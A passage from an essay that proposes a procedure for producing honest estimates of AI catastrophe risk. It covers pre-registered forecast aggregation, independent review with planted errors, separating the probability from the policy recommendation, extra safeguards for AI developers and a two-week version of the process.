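| Sceptics | 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| **All 12** | | **2.5%** | **1%** |

The plan specified the median of all 12 forecasts, which is 2.5%. The mean would have been about 8%, and the geometric mean of the odds would have given 1.9%. Without the plan, the group could have chosen the mean and defended it sincerely. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts worked well on the tournament's 38 resolved questions, but nobody knows whether it works for questions like this one.

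The median also depends on who is in the group. If two more people who estimated 20% had replaced the two most sceptical members, the median would have been 6.5%. No neutral rule can determine how many seats each side should get, so the group publishes the three subgroups' medians alongside the combined one. A determined author would try to fill the four seats meant for people without a public position with allies. This is harder if both the sceptic and the group can veto candidates for those seats.

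### The review

A professional society that neither side controls picks two reviewers from a list both have accepted. The group pays the society before the review begins. The reviewers see the plan, both rounds of estimates and the messages between the group and its panel. They give one verdict on the reasoning and another on the conclusion, as METR did. The group has two weeks to point out factual mistakes but can't delay or veto publication. It must answer every comment. To guard against the kind of deflection that IPCC authors used, the society appoints a review editor who decides whether each answer deals with the objection.

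Similar rules made Gujarat's pollution auditors far more honest, but a risk assessment can't be checked by repeating a measurement. The reviewers may also miss most of the errors in the draft, as the *BMJ*'s reviewers did when they were given test papers with planted errors. The group therefore plants ten errors in the draft, five that favour a high estimate and five that favour a low one, and publishes how many of each kind the reviewers found.

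The group could still mislead the reviewers by keeping the important conversations off the record. The reviewers interview several panel members alone, which reduces that risk but can't eliminate it.

### The probability and the recommendation

The final report opens with the question, the 2.5% estimate and the range from 0.01% to 40%. It also gives the 97.5% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. Following Lohn, it shows how each panel member divided 100 points between evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it and ignorance. After the Team B affair, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence recommended that new estimates highlight how they differ from old ones, so the report also lists the higher figures the group has used in its campaigns.

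The recommendation goes in a separate document, which only the group signs. By the panel's median estimates, a halt would lower the risk from 2.5% to 1%, or by 1.5 percentage points. Everyone would bear the losses from a halt whether or not a catastrophe was coming. A halt is therefore worthwhile if a catastrophe would be more than 67 times as bad as those losses, since 1 ÷ 0.015 is about 67. On the sceptics' figures it would have to be 1,000 times as bad, and on the group's own figures only about 8 times.

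The group can argue for a halt without claiming that the risk is 20%. It has to say how bad it thinks a halt would be, including the medical advances people might lose. Readers can disagree with that judgment and still accept the risk estimate. No experiment shows that putting the estimate and the recommendation in separate documents makes authors more honest. A determined author could follow the rule and mention only the recommendation in interviews.

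### What a developer's team would need instead

Suppose an AI developer's safety team wants to show that the risk from its new model is very low. Most of the developer's evidence is private, unlike a campaign group's, so reviewers need more than a complete file. They should be able to rerun a random sample of the tests, read original survey answers and question staff the company hasn't selected. Otherwise they may repeat the company's mistakes, as METR did when it accepted Anthropic's account of its staff survey. The developer may remove secrets from the published review but shouldn't be able to block publication.

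The question's wording also needs different protection, because a developer benefits from a narrow question and can leave out systems it uses only internally. An outsider should set the scope, and the developer should report how hard it tried to make the model misbehave. Employees who own shares in the developer should be able to send reviewers their estimates anonymously.

Campaign groups and developers also need different rules for an unfinished review. A campaign group can publish its estimate marked as unreviewed, and readers can discount it. A developer that releases a model before the review is finished exposes people to any danger the reviewers might have found. The developer's plan should make release wait for the review, or at least require the chief executive to explain publicly why it didn't.

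The campaign group should include several forecasts that will resolve by the end of 2028 and say how each result would change its estimate. Otherwise, it could hold on to its predictions about 2040 even if little happens in the meantime. This safeguard matters less for the developer.

### A version for two weeks

A team of three with two weeks can keep most of the structure and spend about 25 working days in total:

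1. On day 1, agree on the question with one sincere sceptic. Send an outsider a dated note with the question, the method of combining estimates and each author's current estimate.
2. On days 2 to 6, collect evidence. Spend half the time looking for evidence against the team's view, and ask the sceptic for the five strongest items.
3. On day 7, have six people estimate separately, two from each side and two with no public position.
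4. On day 8, hold a two-hour call, collect second estimates and take the median.
5. On days 9 to 12, have one outsider review the draft, with a right to publish.
6. On days 13 and 14, answer the review and write the probability and the recommendation as separate documents.

This version leaves out the planted errors, the second reviewer and the paid team of sceptics. Changing one member of a six-person panel can move the median a long way, so the team should emphasise the range of estimates. A team with only one day should keep the dated note and the separate estimates, which take almost no time, and send the draft to the sceptic.

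### Delay, false balance and borrowed authority

The full procedure takes three months, which is a small delay for this question. If a 2.5% risk were spread evenly over 14 years, less than 0.05 of a percentage point would fall within any three months. A critic could still reasonably object that people who see a disaster coming shouldn't stop to form a panel. If the danger could be concentrated in the next year, or a parliament is about to vote, the group should use the short version, or publish its opinion immediately and label it as an opinion. Reports of specific incidents, such as a model breaking into a company's computers, shouldn't wait for any review. Developers can also object that review delays useful products. In either case, the length of the review should depend on what could go wrong in the meantime.

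The charge of false balance is a stronger objection. Giving climate sceptics a third of the seats on a climate panel would misrepresent the evidence, and equal seats could do the same for AI. But neither side of the AI dispute has yet shown that it forecasts the long run better, so equal seats are a reasonable starting point. The split should change as one side's predictions come true more often. Equal seats also don't require equal praise for the arguments. If the sceptics' file contains three good items and the group's contains twelve, the report should show that.

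The most serious objection to this procedure is that it makes a guess look like a measurement. The 2.5% comes from 12 people reading the same file, and another 12 might have answered 0.5% or 10%. A campaign group or a developer could go through every step mainly so it could call its number independent. It would help to print the range and the points for ignorance on the first page, and to keep the group's name on the cover so that nobody mistakes the report for an official one. The group should also date its estimate and withdraw it after a year unless a new panel repeats the work.
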